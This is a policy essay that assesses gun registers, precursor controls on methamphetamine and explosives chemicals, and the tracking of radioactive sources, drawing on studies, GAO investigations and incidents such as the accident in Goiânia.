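A 1995 Canadian law, passed after a gunman murdered 14 women at a Montreal engineering school, required every gun owner to get a licence and register every rifle and shotgun. Canada had registered handguns since the 1930s, but long guns were far more common, especially in rural areas. The government told Parliament that the programme would cost a net C$2 million because fees would cover nearly all of it. In 2002 the Auditor General projected that it would cost about C$1 billion by 2005 and bring in only C$140 million in fees. Many applications contained errors that staff had to correct, the computer system kept changing, and several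 provinces refused to help run the programme.

The billion dollars paid for licences as well as the register, so it does not prove that registers cost more than licences. By 2010 the police estimated that ending long-gun registration would save only a few million dollars a year. But many owners saw the register as a burden on farmers and hunters that did nothing about smuggled handguns. Parliament abolished it in 2012 and ordered its records of about seven million guns destroyed. Canada kept its owner licences, and since 2022 private sellers have had to confirm with the government that a buyer's licence is valid before handing over a rifle. This lets the authorities check both parties without keeping a list of every gun.

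Quebec wanted to keep its share of the records, lost in the Supreme Court of Canada, and built a new register of its own. By the deadline in January 2019, owners had registered less than a quarter of the province's estimated 1.6 million long guns, though more followed later. New York did worse with a 2013 law that required owners of military-style rifles to register them. State figures released in 2015 showed about 44,000 registered weapons, while the gun industry estimated that the state had around a million. The industry opposed the law and may have overestimated, but the state had no count of its own to check the estimate against. A government cannot measure how many people have ignored a new register unless it already knows roughly how many guns there are.

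Some owners do not register their guns because they fear that registration will lead to confiscation, and New York City provides a precedent. The city began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967. After it banned some semi-automatic rifles in 1991, it sent letters only to the registered owners of those rifles, telling them to surrender the guns, disable them or move them out of the city.

The US Constitution creates another difficulty for registers. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), federal prosecutors had charged Miles Haynes with possessing an unregistered short-barrelled shotgun. Under the National Firearms Act at the time, people who had acquired such a weapon lawfully generally did not have to register it again. The duty to register therefore fell mainly on people who had broken the Act's other rules, and registering would have given the authorities evidence against them. The Supreme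 Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a full defence to the charge.

After the ruling, the government could still prosecute a felon for having a gun, but it could not punish someone for failing to register one if registering meant confessing to a crime. Congress rewrote the Act later that year so that the maker, importer or seller registers the weapon and prosecutors cannot use the registration to prove an earlier offence. It also gave existing holders a one-month amnesty to register. Since then, a person who finds an unregistered machine gun in a grandparent's attic has had no way to register it. The privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not companies, so a legislature has more freedom to demand records from firms.

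### Why machine guns are a special case

After these changes the machine gun register became the tightest control on any gun in private hands in the United States. A buyer must send ATF fingerprints and a photograph, pay the tax and wait for approval before taking the weapon. This applies even when the seller is a private owner, which closes the private sale gap. In 2016 ATF counted about 176,000 machine guns that ordinary civilians could still buy from one another, and there are very few known homicides with lawfully registered machine guns.

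Much of this success comes from when Congress acted. Few civilians owned machine guns in 1934, so the register could grow with the stock. When Congress closed it in 1986, ATF already had a list, with serial numbers, of the weapons that owners could keep. The freeze in supply has since pushed prices into the tens of thousands of dollars, which gives owners a strong reason to store their guns carefully and obey the law. Most criminals can also do what they want with a pistol, so they have little need to steal a machine gun.

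Exemptions for existing owners work much less well without such a list. From 1994 to 2004, Congress banned the manufacture of many military-style rifles and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, but let people keep and sell those they already had. The exemption covered an estimated 1.5 million rifles and well over 20 million magazines, and no federal register recorded who held them. Australia avoided this problem in 1996 by making owners sell their newly banned guns to the government, which collected about 650,000. Congress has never been willing to pay for and confiscate guns in this way.

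The machine gun register also does not control weapons made outside it. A coin-sized part, which people can buy online or print at home, turns an ordinary semi-automatic pistol into a machine gun. US law treats the part itself as a machine gun, so possessing an unregistered one is a serious crime. ATF recovered 814 of these parts between 2012 and 2016, and 5,454 in the next five years.

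## Does controlling chemical precursors keep the final product from being made?

A register of machine guns does little about guns made at home. Illegal drugs and terrorist bombs are even harder to control this way, because hardly any come from a licensed factory. Governments have therefore tried to control precursors, substances with ordinary uses that are also ingredients of explosives, drugs or chemical weapons. These laws have sometimes cut production sharply, but the effect has tended to fade as producers changed ingredients or suppliers, or moved to another country.

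### Why control an ingredient, and how?

Someone who makes methamphetamine in a garage can hide the garage, the drug and the customers, but still has to get the main ingredient from somebody else. In the United States, this was long ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which drug companies use in cold medicines. Making either one takes a complex industrial plant. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by the Portland *Oregonian*, reports that only nine factories in the world made them. Regulators can inspect so few factories much more easily than they can find thousands of garages.

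The advantage shrinks as the ingredient moves towards the consumer. The factories sell to importers, who sell to medicine makers and wholesalers, who supply tens of thousands of shops. Almost everyone who buys the medicine has a cold. Explosive precursors are similar, since the same chemical may go to mines, farms and bombers.

Lawmakers can regulate such a substance in several ways without taking it away from its lawful users. A threshold limits the rules to large or concentrated amounts, so most customers never notice them. Identification rules require buyers to prove who they are and shops to record the sale. Reporting rules rely on sellers to notice and report suspicious orders, such as one from a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for. Stricter laws require a licence or allow sales only to businesses.

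Reporting suspicious buyers works poorly when nearly all buyers are innocent. Suppose a million people buy a medicine in a month and 100 of them want it to make illegal drugs. If sellers correctly flag 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, the police receive 90 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. Licensing avoids this problem by checking people before they buy, but few people would apply for a licence to treat a cold.

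### The 1988 UN convention

Article 12 of the UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking made precursor control an international duty. It covers substances listed in two tables, which a UN commission can extend by a two-thirds vote. Governments must take the measures they consider appropriate to prevent lawfully held substances from passing into unlawful hands, which is known as diversion. They must also monitor manufacture and distribution within their borders, which they may do by licensing the businesses involved.

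The convention is more specific about international trade. Governments must watch for suspicious shipments, warn each other about them, and seize goods when there is enough evidence that they are meant for making drugs. Traders must label their shipments properly and keep the paperwork for at least two years. An importing country can also ask to be told before substances in the first table are shipped, which gives it time to check that the buyer exists.

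These are mostly transfer rules for companies. Another article requires countries to criminalise possession of the listed substances, subject to their constitutions, but only where the holder knows they are for illegal manufacture. Prosecutors therefore have to prove what the holder knew, much as British prosecutors had to prove intent before 1883. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules also depend on purpose, since they allow countries to hold toxic chemicals for peaceful uses.

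Article 12 does not cover medicines from which the listed substance cannot be easily recovered. This is reasonable in principle, but it requires governments to judge correctly what a determined producer can do with a medicine. The United States misjudged this in its first law on these chemicals, also from 1988, which regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but exempted tablets made from it.

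### The supply shock of 1995

Methamphetamine producers turned to ephedrine tablets, and Congress responded with a 1993 law that regulated the tablets and gave the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) more oversight of suppliers. In May 1995 the DEA closed two companies thought to supply more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine.

Dobkin and Nicosia studied the consequences in *The War on Drugs* (2009), mainly with data from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50%, and admissions for drug treatment by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55%.

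Felony arrests for methamphetamine offences also halved, but there was no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Many police forces believed that the drug drove both, but it probably caused less crime than they thought. Hardened criminals are unlikely to have kept their supply while casual users lost theirs, because use fell steeply among arrested people.

The shortage did not last. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. An Office of Justice Programs summary of the DEA's work in this period describes traffickers turning to substitute precursors and diverting shipments from other American and foreign distributors.

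This was still an unusually large effect for drug enforcement. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes the study's explanation that success came from "a highly concentrated input supply market". The approach would be less promising for cocaine or heroin, which have more scattered sources. Some inputs of AI models are concentrated too, notably advanced chips, though distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) can replace part of the work.

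The evidence comes from a single event, so other changes in 1995 might have contributed, though it is hard to think of another that would triple the price so suddenly and then let it fall back. The study is a weaker guide to ordinary enforcement, which rarely removes half of a supply at once.

### Limits at the pharmacy counter

When wholesale supplies became harder to get, many small producers bought cold medicine from ordinary shops. 35 states restricted these sales between 2004 and 2006. They capped how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers. In 2006 a federal law imposed similar rules nationwide.

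*Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) compared states that had already imposed the restrictions with states that had not. It estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no change in methamphetamine use.

The 36% figure is based on laboratories police discovered. In an average state, they had been discovering about 14 a month, and the laws reduced this by about five. Fewer discoveries could in principle mean that producers had become better at hiding. But some police officers used the new logbooks to visit people whose names kept appearing, which would have led to more discoveries. The true fall in the number of laboratories may therefore have been larger.

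Simple before-and-after figures are less reliable than the comparison between states, which removes the trend the states share. The DEA testified in 2005 that laboratory seizures had fallen by 51% in the first year of Oklahoma's law, but laboratory discoveries across the country had started to fall before most states acted.

The restrictions mainly affected smaller producers. Dobkin and colleagues estimated a fall of 22% for the largest laboratories, which could have been due to chance. After allowing for laboratory size, they estimated that the laws cut production capacity within a state by 26%, or by 17% if they had no effect on the larger laboratories.

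They measured consumption with drug tests from workplaces and hospitals. The estimated change in the workplace tests was almost exactly zero, and the hospital tests, which were less precise, also showed no clear fall. The street price, which had averaged $49 a gram, barely changed, and purity may have risen slightly. Arrests for selling or possessing drugs of this type did not clearly change.

These results make sense if the local laboratories were only a minor source. The DEA estimated that small and medium-sized laboratories in the United States produced 35% of the methamphetamine consumed there in 2004, while more than half probably came from Mexico. Cutting that 35% by a quarter would remove less than a tenth of the total supply, even if nobody replaced it. The workplace tests could not rule out a fall in use of several per cent, so the laws may have had a small effect that the study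 missed. But the steady price suggests that other producers quickly made up the shortfall.

By closing a third of home laboratories, the laws still protected families, neighbours and police officers from fires and toxic waste, even if drug users consumed as much as before. But the laws also made millions of people with colds queue at a counter and show identification, and shops had to keep the records. Dobkin and colleagues did not estimate these burdens.

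### How producers got round the rules

The restrictions on shops were the last step in a long effort to control precursors. According to Dobkin and colleagues, each earlier federal law led producers to switch to a source that was still unregulated.

| US law | What it brought under control | What producers could still get |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Bulk powder | Tablets |
| 1993 | Ephedrine tablets | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
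| 1996 | Larger sales of medicines containing either | The same medicines in blister packs |
| 2000 | Smaller sales as well | Blister packs |
| State laws from 2004, federal law in force from 2006 | Medicines in ordinary shops | Finished methamphetamine from abroad |

Congress took three to six years to close each gap, but the 1995 price spike suggests that producers needed only months to find the next one. Congress made each exemption to spare a large group of honest buyers, but the exempt products were also the obvious next source of precursors for illegal producers.

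The last move in the table took production to Mexico, outside the reach of American law. Between 2004 and 2006, seizures of methamphetamine at the south-western border rose by 19% and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look, but both increases are consistent with the stable price and consumption. Mexico then imposed its own restrictions and by 2008 had banned most products containing pseudoephedrine. The large producers there switched to different starting chemicals.

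Methamphetamine has since reached places where it used to be rare. *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time* reports that seizures in Pennsylvania rose by 1,500% between 2008 and 2023, and that trafficking had lowered prices and increased potency. Precursor laws did not prevent this, and they may have contributed to it by weakening local producers and making room for larger ones.

Something similar happened in the Czech Republic, where many people made methamphetamine in small batches. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that regulation did not clearly reduce arrests or non-fatal poisonings. Organised criminals and foreign nationals became more involved. Small producers may have to give up when they can no longer buy enough of the ingredients at pharmacies, but gangs can import them in bulk.

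Producers can also use an ingredient that the law does not yet list. A "designer precursor" is a close chemical relative of a controlled substance and has no known lawful use outside research. The European Union has mostly dealt with new precursors by adding them to its lists. DB Recovery Resources' *EU controls 9 drug precursors* (2026) describes one such addition, of eight chemicals linked to synthetic cathinones (a family of stimulants) and one linked to amphetamine.

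The European Commission wants to replace its two drug-precursor regulations with one law covering trade inside and outside the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026). The new law would ban designer precursors but let researchers use certain substances under a licence or after notifying the authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament backed the plan in November by 85 votes to four. Their version would also require online marketplaces to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live.

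A ban can work for these chemicals because few people have a good reason to want them. It would not have worked for pseudoephedrine in the 1990s and would not work for fertiliser.

### Europe's rules on explosive precursors

Drug producers need ingredients continually, so a shortage soon affects drug prices and hospital admissions. A bomber may need to buy ingredients only once, which gives sellers fewer chances to notice something odd and leaves researchers with almost nothing to measure. But a bomber is often an amateur with no smuggling network, so an obstacle that a drug gang would soon get round might stop or expose that person.

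The EU's first law on explosives precursors, Regulation 98/2013, took effect in September 2014. It barred the general public from acquiring, possessing or using certain chemicals above set concentrations. But each country could issue licences instead or, for some chemicals, require only that sellers record the buyer's details. Someone barred from buying a chemical in one country could therefore look for easier rules in another.

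Terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, and Manchester and Parsons Green in 2017, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). All four attacks came after the regulation took effect. The regulation may have prevented other attacks, but it left gaps that determined groups could exploit.

The European Union's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) replaced it in February 2021. The new regulation added chemicals to the restricted list and ended the option of merely recording buyers. Countries can still license members of the public, but only up to a maximum concentration. The authority must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, where they will store it, whether something weaker would do, and whether they have a criminal record. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a transaction within 24 hours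 of considering it suspicious.

Most governments chose not to issue licences. Of the 27 EU member states and Norway, 17 have a ban and eight others license at least one substance, according to the European Commission's list from November 2025.

The regulation works as a possession rule for the public and a transfer rule for businesses. If the police find a restricted chemical in the flat of someone without a licence, they don't have to trace the seller or prove that the person planned to make a bomb. Businesses and farmers can hold the same chemical without a licence, but they have to tell the seller who they are, what their trade is and what they want the chemical for.

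An attacker can exploit this by posing as a business. In Norway, before the EU had any such law, Anders Breivik registered a farming company and bought fertiliser through it. Norwegian customs had also passed his name to the security service because of a small purchase of chemicals from Poland, but the security service did not follow it up. Breivik's bomb killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011. Suspicious-transaction reporting can fail in this way even when a report is correct, because the purchase looks trivial beside an investigator's other cases.

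It is not yet clear whether the stricter regulation works better. The Commission had until February 2, 2026 to evaluate it. It held a public consultation in the spring of 2025 and was still working on the evaluation that November. It had already announced by July 2024 that it would revise the rules. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that follows the proposal, describes the aims as fixing the shortcomings that the evaluation finds and possibly covering other chemicals that attackers could misuse.

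Hobby chemists have objected to any expansion of the regulation. In a petition on openPetition, they argue that no public evidence shows it has prevented a single attack, and that it criminalizes students, teachers and amateurs. Their complaint about the lack of public evidence is fair, but that lack tells us little about how well the law works, because a would-be bomber who gives up after a shop refuses a sale leaves no record, and the police have reasons not to publicize the ones they catch. Governments could at least publish how many reports they receive and how many lead to an arrest.

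### What the United States left unfinished

Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser and an ingredient in mining explosives. It was the main explosive in the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people in April 1995. In December 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate its sale.

The order is still law, in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of the sale and transfer of ammonium nitrate*. Buyers and sellers would have to register, and the department would check their names against the terrorist watchlist, normally within 72 hours. Sellers would verify each buyer's identity, keep a record of each sale for two years and report any theft within a day. The part headed "Taking possession" forbids only buying the chemical without registering, so someone who already had a stockpile would not need to register until they bought more.

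Congress gave the department 90 days to decide how much ammonium nitrate a mixture must contain before the rules apply. The choice is difficult because a low threshold covers ordinary fertiliser blends, while a high one lets sellers avoid the rules by diluting the product. The department asked for comments in October 2008 and proposed a rule in August 2011. In June 2019 it was inviting comments on a laboratory's technical report, according to *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations* from CISA, its infrastructure security agency. The department never issued a final rule, so the registration scheme never began.

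The department also asked the National Academies to look beyond this one chemical. Their 2018 study ranked the precursors that bombers had used or could use, traced how companies sell them, and compared several ways to restrict retail sales. CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program (ANSP)* notes that the study weighed economic costs as well as security.

The options ranged from banning sales to the public to voluntary steps such as training shop staff to spot suspicious customers, with licensing buyers and recording sales in between. A ban burdens lawful amateurs the most. Licensing lets those who are willing to apply keep buying, but the government has to run the checks. Recording sales is easier on buyers but creates work for every shop, and it may help the police only after an attack. Voluntary steps impose little burden but depend on sellers' goodwill.

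The study did not choose between them and called for a more detailed analysis of specific proposals. It recommended that governments concentrate on retail and online sales and consider several chemicals together. A rule on ammonium nitrate alone would do little to stop an attacker who could buy another chemical.

The country did have a working possession rule for large holders. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required facilities to declare dangerous chemicals above certain amounts. The government then identified the facilities at highest risk, approved their security plans and inspected them. By 2023 it had classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026).

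The system relied on companies to report the chemicals they held. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off the ammonium nitrate inside and killed 15 people. The company had far more than the amount it was required to report, but it had never told the Department of Homeland Security, so the department's inspectors did not know about the site and could not visit it.

Congress had never made the programme permanent. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick Senate vote and the programme's legal authority expired. The government can no longer require facilities to declare their chemicals, assess their own security or fix weaknesses such as the unmonitored intrusion alarms that inspectors used to find.

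The lapse also ended the screening of staff against the terrorist watchlist. At the time, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people, which cost the agency about $500,000 a year. Companies cannot do this themselves because they have no access to the list. Officials and companies told GAO that the screening was the most serious loss, though CISA has not formally assessed how ending the programme affected security.

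CISA still offers voluntary advice and training, but its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025. In September 2026, GAO recommended that CISA offer watchlist checks to facilities that want them. The Department of Homeland Security did not agree to do so.

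## What does it take to track radioactive sources, and how has tracking failed?

Radioactive sources are small amounts of radioactive material, usually sealed in a capsule, that people use to treat cancer, sterilise medical instruments and find flaws in welds. The US government watches them much more closely than it now watches dangerous chemicals. A national record lists the most dangerous sources by serial number. But a company selling a somewhat weaker source does not have to check the buyer's licence with the regulator, and federal rules rarely make owners dispose of sources they no longer use.

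### When only the government could own nuclear fuel

The United States once had even stricter rules for another kind of nuclear material. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned all fissionable material, mainly the enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. A 1954 law let companies build and run reactors, but they had to lease the fuel from the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge.

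State ownership suited a material that only the government made and that went mostly into weapons, but it was less suitable for a commercial industry. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility announced that it would buy a large reactor, which it expected to compete with coal. If other utilities followed, the government would have to finance and own the fuel for all their reactors. Congress ended compulsory state ownership in August 1964. President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, attributed the change to progress in nuclear power since 1954.

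The U.S. Congress's *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) allowed private ownership but kept government control over possession, use and production, and left the Commission responsible for security and public safety. Utilities already held fuel they did not own under licences that set rules for handling it, and after 1964 they needed the same licences for fuel they owned.

State ownership had not guaranteed good accounting either. In 1965 officials found that a private plant in Pennsylvania, which processed uranium for the government, could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the government owned.

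### How danger decides the category

Radioactive sources are far more numerous than reactors, and most could not hurt anyone badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore sorts them into five categories in its Code of Conduct, which the United States and other countries endorsed in 2003. GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023) explains that experts estimate the smallest amount of each radioactive substance that could permanently injure a person who handles it, and that a source's category depends on how many times that amount it contains.

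The table applies this to caesium-137, a common source material in hospitals. The curie is a unit of radioactivity.

| Category | Multiple of the injurious amount | Caesium-137, in curies | Handling time that could cause permanent injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | 2,700 or more | A few minutes |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | 27 to 2,700 | Minutes to hours |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 2.7 to 27 | Some hours |
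| 4 and 5 | Less than 1 | Less than 2.7 | Permanent injury is unlikely |

Other substances have different thresholds. Category 2 starts at 16 curies for americium-241, which oil companies lower into wells to study the rock. A source also weakens with age, but often slowly. Caesium-137 loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years, so a 2,000-curie source would take nearly 190 years to drop out of category 2.

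### What American licences require

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses radioactive sources in some states, and 40 "agreement states" license them under rules compatible with the NRC's. The NRC (2026) counts about 2,700 specific licences of its own and about 20,000 licensees in the agreement states.

To get a specific licence, a hospital or company applies to the regulator, which decides what it may hold, how much and for what purpose. Under a general licence, a regulation permits anyone who meets its conditions to hold a source without individual approval. A factory may use a general licence for a fixed gauge that measures the liquid level in a tank, though it must register some of these devices. In May 2026 the NRC proposed a similar option for portable gauges and some diagnostic medical uses. Users would register, pay a fee and certify that they understood the rules.

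Like Britain's first explosives law, the early American rules on radioactive sources dealt mainly with accidents. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered many licensees to improve their security. NRC's *Physical Protection of Byproduct Material* (2013) made these orders permanent rules, 10 CFR Part 37. The rules cover category 1 and 2 quantities of 16 substances, and the country has about 80,000 such quantities.

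Regulators also had to find out where the sources were. In 2003 GAO reported that nobody knew how many sealed sources the United States had, because regulators counted licensees rather than sources. The National Source Tracking System has filled this gap for categories 1 and 2 since January 2009, but it does not cover category 3.

### One source from purchase to disposal

Suppose a hospital wants a machine containing 2,000 curies of caesium-137 to irradiate donated blood, which prevents a rare but often fatal reaction to transfusions. It applies for a specific licence. If the regulator does not already know the hospital, the regulator sends an inspector before approving the application.

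A manufacturer cannot ship a category 2 source to a hospital until it has checked the hospital's licence, either with the regulator or through an online system. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) notes that the NRC thought it impractical to automate this check fully. A licence sets a maximum quantity, so someone has to work out whether another source would put the hospital over its limit.

The manufacturer then reports the shipment to the tracking system and the hospital reports its arrival, each by the end of the next business day. The record includes the substance, its activity, the manufacturer, the model and serial numbers, and the hospital's address, but not the lorry's location during the journey.

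At the hospital, the machine goes into a secure area with equipment that detects intruders. Anyone who will have unescorted access must pass a background investigation, including an FBI fingerprint check. Under the rules described in NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), the hospital verifies at least weekly that the source is still there. Once a year it retrains its security staff and reviews its plans with the local police.

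When the hospital stops using the machine, it can leave it in the secure area indefinitely, as long as it keeps following these rules. Commercial waste sites generally cannot take this much caesium. The hospital can wait for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, to collect the source, or pay a broker to arrange its removal. In both cases, the department takes ownership of the source before disposing of it.

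Someone with permission to handle a well-tracked source can still misuse it, as the anthrax case suggested for pathogens. In April 2019, a technician in Arizona stole three devices containing iridium-192 from work. According to a court filing cited by GAO, the technician meant to release the material at a nearby shopping mall, but police arrested the technician first, after a two-hour standoff.

### What GAO's investigators were able to buy

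The rules are weaker for category 3 sources. A seller must still check that the buyer has a licence, but it can do so by looking at a copy, without asking the authority that supposedly issued the licence.

GAO has tested the system three times by sending investigators to pose as buyers. In 2007 they obtained a genuine NRC licence for a shell company that nobody had visited, and sellers committed to supply them with a dangerous quantity of material. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) reports that the NRC suspended licensing on June 1 and, less than two weeks later, began to require a site visit or a face-to-face meeting before issuing most new licences. But the NRC (2007) rejected GAO's view of the danger, and compared the radiation from a bomb made with the material to that from a CAT scan.

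In 2016 investigators set up three shell companies and obtained a licence for one. Sellers agreed to supply that company with several category 3 quantities of radioactive material, which would have added up to a category 2 quantity. An NRC spokeswoman told Exchange Monitor that the agency had since retrained all its licensing staff. The training might help staff stop false applicants, but it would not help sellers recognise a false licence.

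In the last test, which GAO reported in 2022, investigators used forged licences to buy a category 3 quantity of radioactive material from each of two American companies. They refused the shipments on arrival, so the material went back to the sellers. Larger purchases would have triggered a check with the regulator, but several small ones did not, even though a buyer could combine them into a larger quantity.

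During the same investigation, a foreign seller asked a state regulator to check the forged licence, although no American rule required this. The state realised it was fake and called the FBI. This was only one case, but it suggests that such checks could work well without new technology.

### Why the rule stayed the same

The NRC agreed that sellers should have to verify licences and could have required this immediately, but it decided against an emergency order. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger* quotes the NRC's concern about "unintended impacts" on medical, academic and industrial users. NRC staff instead drafted an ordinary rule that would have made sellers of category 3 quantities verify each licence with the issuing authority or through the online system.

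In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two on the draft, with the fifth seat vacant. The NRC then discontinued the work (Federal Register, 2024). A tie in 2009 had also defeated a plan to add category 3 sources to the tracking system. In June 2024 NRC staff told GAO they had no further plans to require the licence check.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) disagree mainly about what counts as harm. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, and its radiation would probably kill few people. The NRC bases its security rules on prompt deaths and severe health effects from radiation, so it sees little reason to tighten them for category 3 sources. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) argues that the NRC should also count evacuation, cleanup and lost business. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research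 centre, estimated that one bomb with a category 1 or category 3 quantity could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage.

An accident in Seattle supports GAO on this point. In May 2019 an NNSA subcontractor accidentally breached a caesium source at a medical centre, releasing about 1.25 curies. That is a category 4 quantity, which is unlikely to cause permanent injury. But the caesium spread through the ventilation and the lift shaft, and the building stayed closed until April 2021. The NNSA put the total cost at $156 million. The categories measure the danger to someone who handles a source, so they are a poor guide to the cost if the material is scattered.

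GAO calculated from NRC estimates that tracking category 3 sources and keeping all their licences in a central database would cost about $27 million over ten years. The system would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of one such attack during the decade by about one in a thousand. Nobody can say whether it would, since no one is known to have detonated a dirty bomb, and a thief could still steal a tracked source. But checking a licence by phone should cost much less than tracking, and GAO has shown three times that sellers will deal with a false buyer.

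In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations, and in April 2026 it proposed to relax Part 37. Hospitals and companies would no longer have to verify category 2 sources weekly, test their alarms under a formal programme or reinvestigate staff every ten years. They would retrain staff and consult the police every three years unless something important changed. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed March 31, 2027 as the date for the final rule.

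Some of these changes look reasonable. According to the NRC, no reinvestigation since 2013 has led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access. Its argument about weekly checks is weaker. The NRC says staff handle many category 2 sources every day and would notice if one disappeared. That is true of a device for inspecting welds, but not of an old irradiator in a locked room, where the alarms would be the main protection against theft. The proposal also doesn't address category 3, so it would leave the gap that GAO found.

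### The abandoned source in Goiânia

The worst known accident with an abandoned source happened because a licence holder left it behind. In 1985 a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved to new premises and left a treatment machine containing caesium-137 in the old building without telling the licensing authority. In September 1987 two people looking for scrap metal removed the source, damaged its capsule and sold it to a scrap dealer. The powder inside glowed blue in the dark, and the dealer shared it with relatives and friends. More than two weeks passed before a physicist identified the danger.

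The accident killed four people and caused radiation burns in 28, according to the IAEA's *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988). Workers demolished seven homes and various other buildings and removed topsoil from large areas, producing 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste. The IAEA also reports that a monitoring station in a stadium screened more than 112,000 people over the next two months, and that hundreds needed decontamination.

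The waste is now buried outside the city. It must remain isolated for 300 years, according to the International Radiation Protection Association's *Goiania's Legacy*. That is about ten half-lives of caesium-137, after which about a thousandth of the caesium will remain.

The source held about 1,375 curies when the capsule broke, so it would fall into category 2 today. A national register would have shown that the clinic was responsible for the source, but a register alone would not have removed the machine from the building. An inspector would also have had to notice that the clinic had moved and make it deal with the source.

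Radiation can help the authorities find a source that its owner no longer controls, but only if someone is looking. In October 2023, police in Houston used detectors from a federal programme to find four discarded sources in a scrapyard before anyone broke them open. Without a detector, people may mistake a source for ordinary metal, as they did in Goiânia.

### Why disposal costs create orphan sources

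Regulators call a source an "orphan" if it is dangerous enough to need regulating but is outside their control. It may never have been registered, or it may have been lost, abandoned or stolen. Many orphans begin as disused sources, which the owner still holds but no longer needs. They can do harm long after their owners have lost interest in them, and so can old copies of model weights.

The cost of disposal gives owners a reason to delay. A broker told GAO that disposing of a category 2 quantity of caesium-137 may cost $200,000 to $220,000. Owners face this cost after the machine has stopped earning money, and some said they had not known about it when they bought the machine. The NRC requires disposal only when a licensee ends all its licensed activities at a location. Until then, it considers a disused source secure because the ordinary security rules still apply. But in 2014 it acknowledged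 that the longer a source stays unused, the more likely it is to be abandoned or left unsecured.

Regulators could make buyers set aside money for disposal when they buy a source. In 2023, the NRC required this financial guarantee for sealed caesium-137 only above 100,000 curies, about 3,700 times the threshold for category 2. The hospital with the 2,000-curie machine would not have needed one. The NRC was then planning to extend the guarantees to more category 1 and 2 sources by the end of 2027. Its May 2026 proposal would instead generally lower the guarantees that licensees must provide for decommissioning.

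The federal government pays for much of the disposal. The NNSA expected to spend almost $59 million in fiscal year 2022 to remove and replace irradiators, most of which contained caesium. It offers hospitals subsidies to switch to X-ray machines, which leave no radioactive source to dispose of. This spending gets dangerous material out of hospitals, and one medical official told GAO that their facility would otherwise have kept its sources. But an owner who expects the government to collect a source for free has little reason to save for its disposal.

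Some sources have no permanent disposal route at any price. American suppliers stopped providing americium-241 in 2003, so oil companies have since relied on imports. Much of this material is too hazardous for commercial waste sites. The only deep repository in the United States is restricted to defence waste, and the Department of Energy has ruled that foreign material does not qualify. The NNSA estimates that the country has up to 1,000 foreign category 3 americium sources, and hundreds of them have probably reached the end of their working lives.

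These sources are also hard to trace. Oil companies sell them to one another and sometimes go bankrupt when prices fall. Wear can make the serial numbers on the casings unreadable. Regulators often have no central record of who holds the sources, because most are in category 3. Stricter rules for larger sources may have encouraged companies to keep their sources in category 3. GAO reports that the National Academy of Sciences found in 2008 that several firms had considered redesigning their tools to use sources just below the category 2 threshold.

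A company can also keep several category 3 sources in one storeroom without following Part 37, even if they add up to a category 2 quantity. The rule counts them together only if a thief could reach them all by breaching a single barrier, so sources in separate locked containers are counted separately.

Several states have gone further than the NRC. Texas, Florida and Oregon generally require owners to dispose of a source after two years without use, or explain why they need to keep it. Oregon tracks category 3 sources and charges owners an annual fee for the sources they hold. Illinois requires a financial guarantee for most category 3 sources, so that there is money for disposal even if the owner goes out of business.

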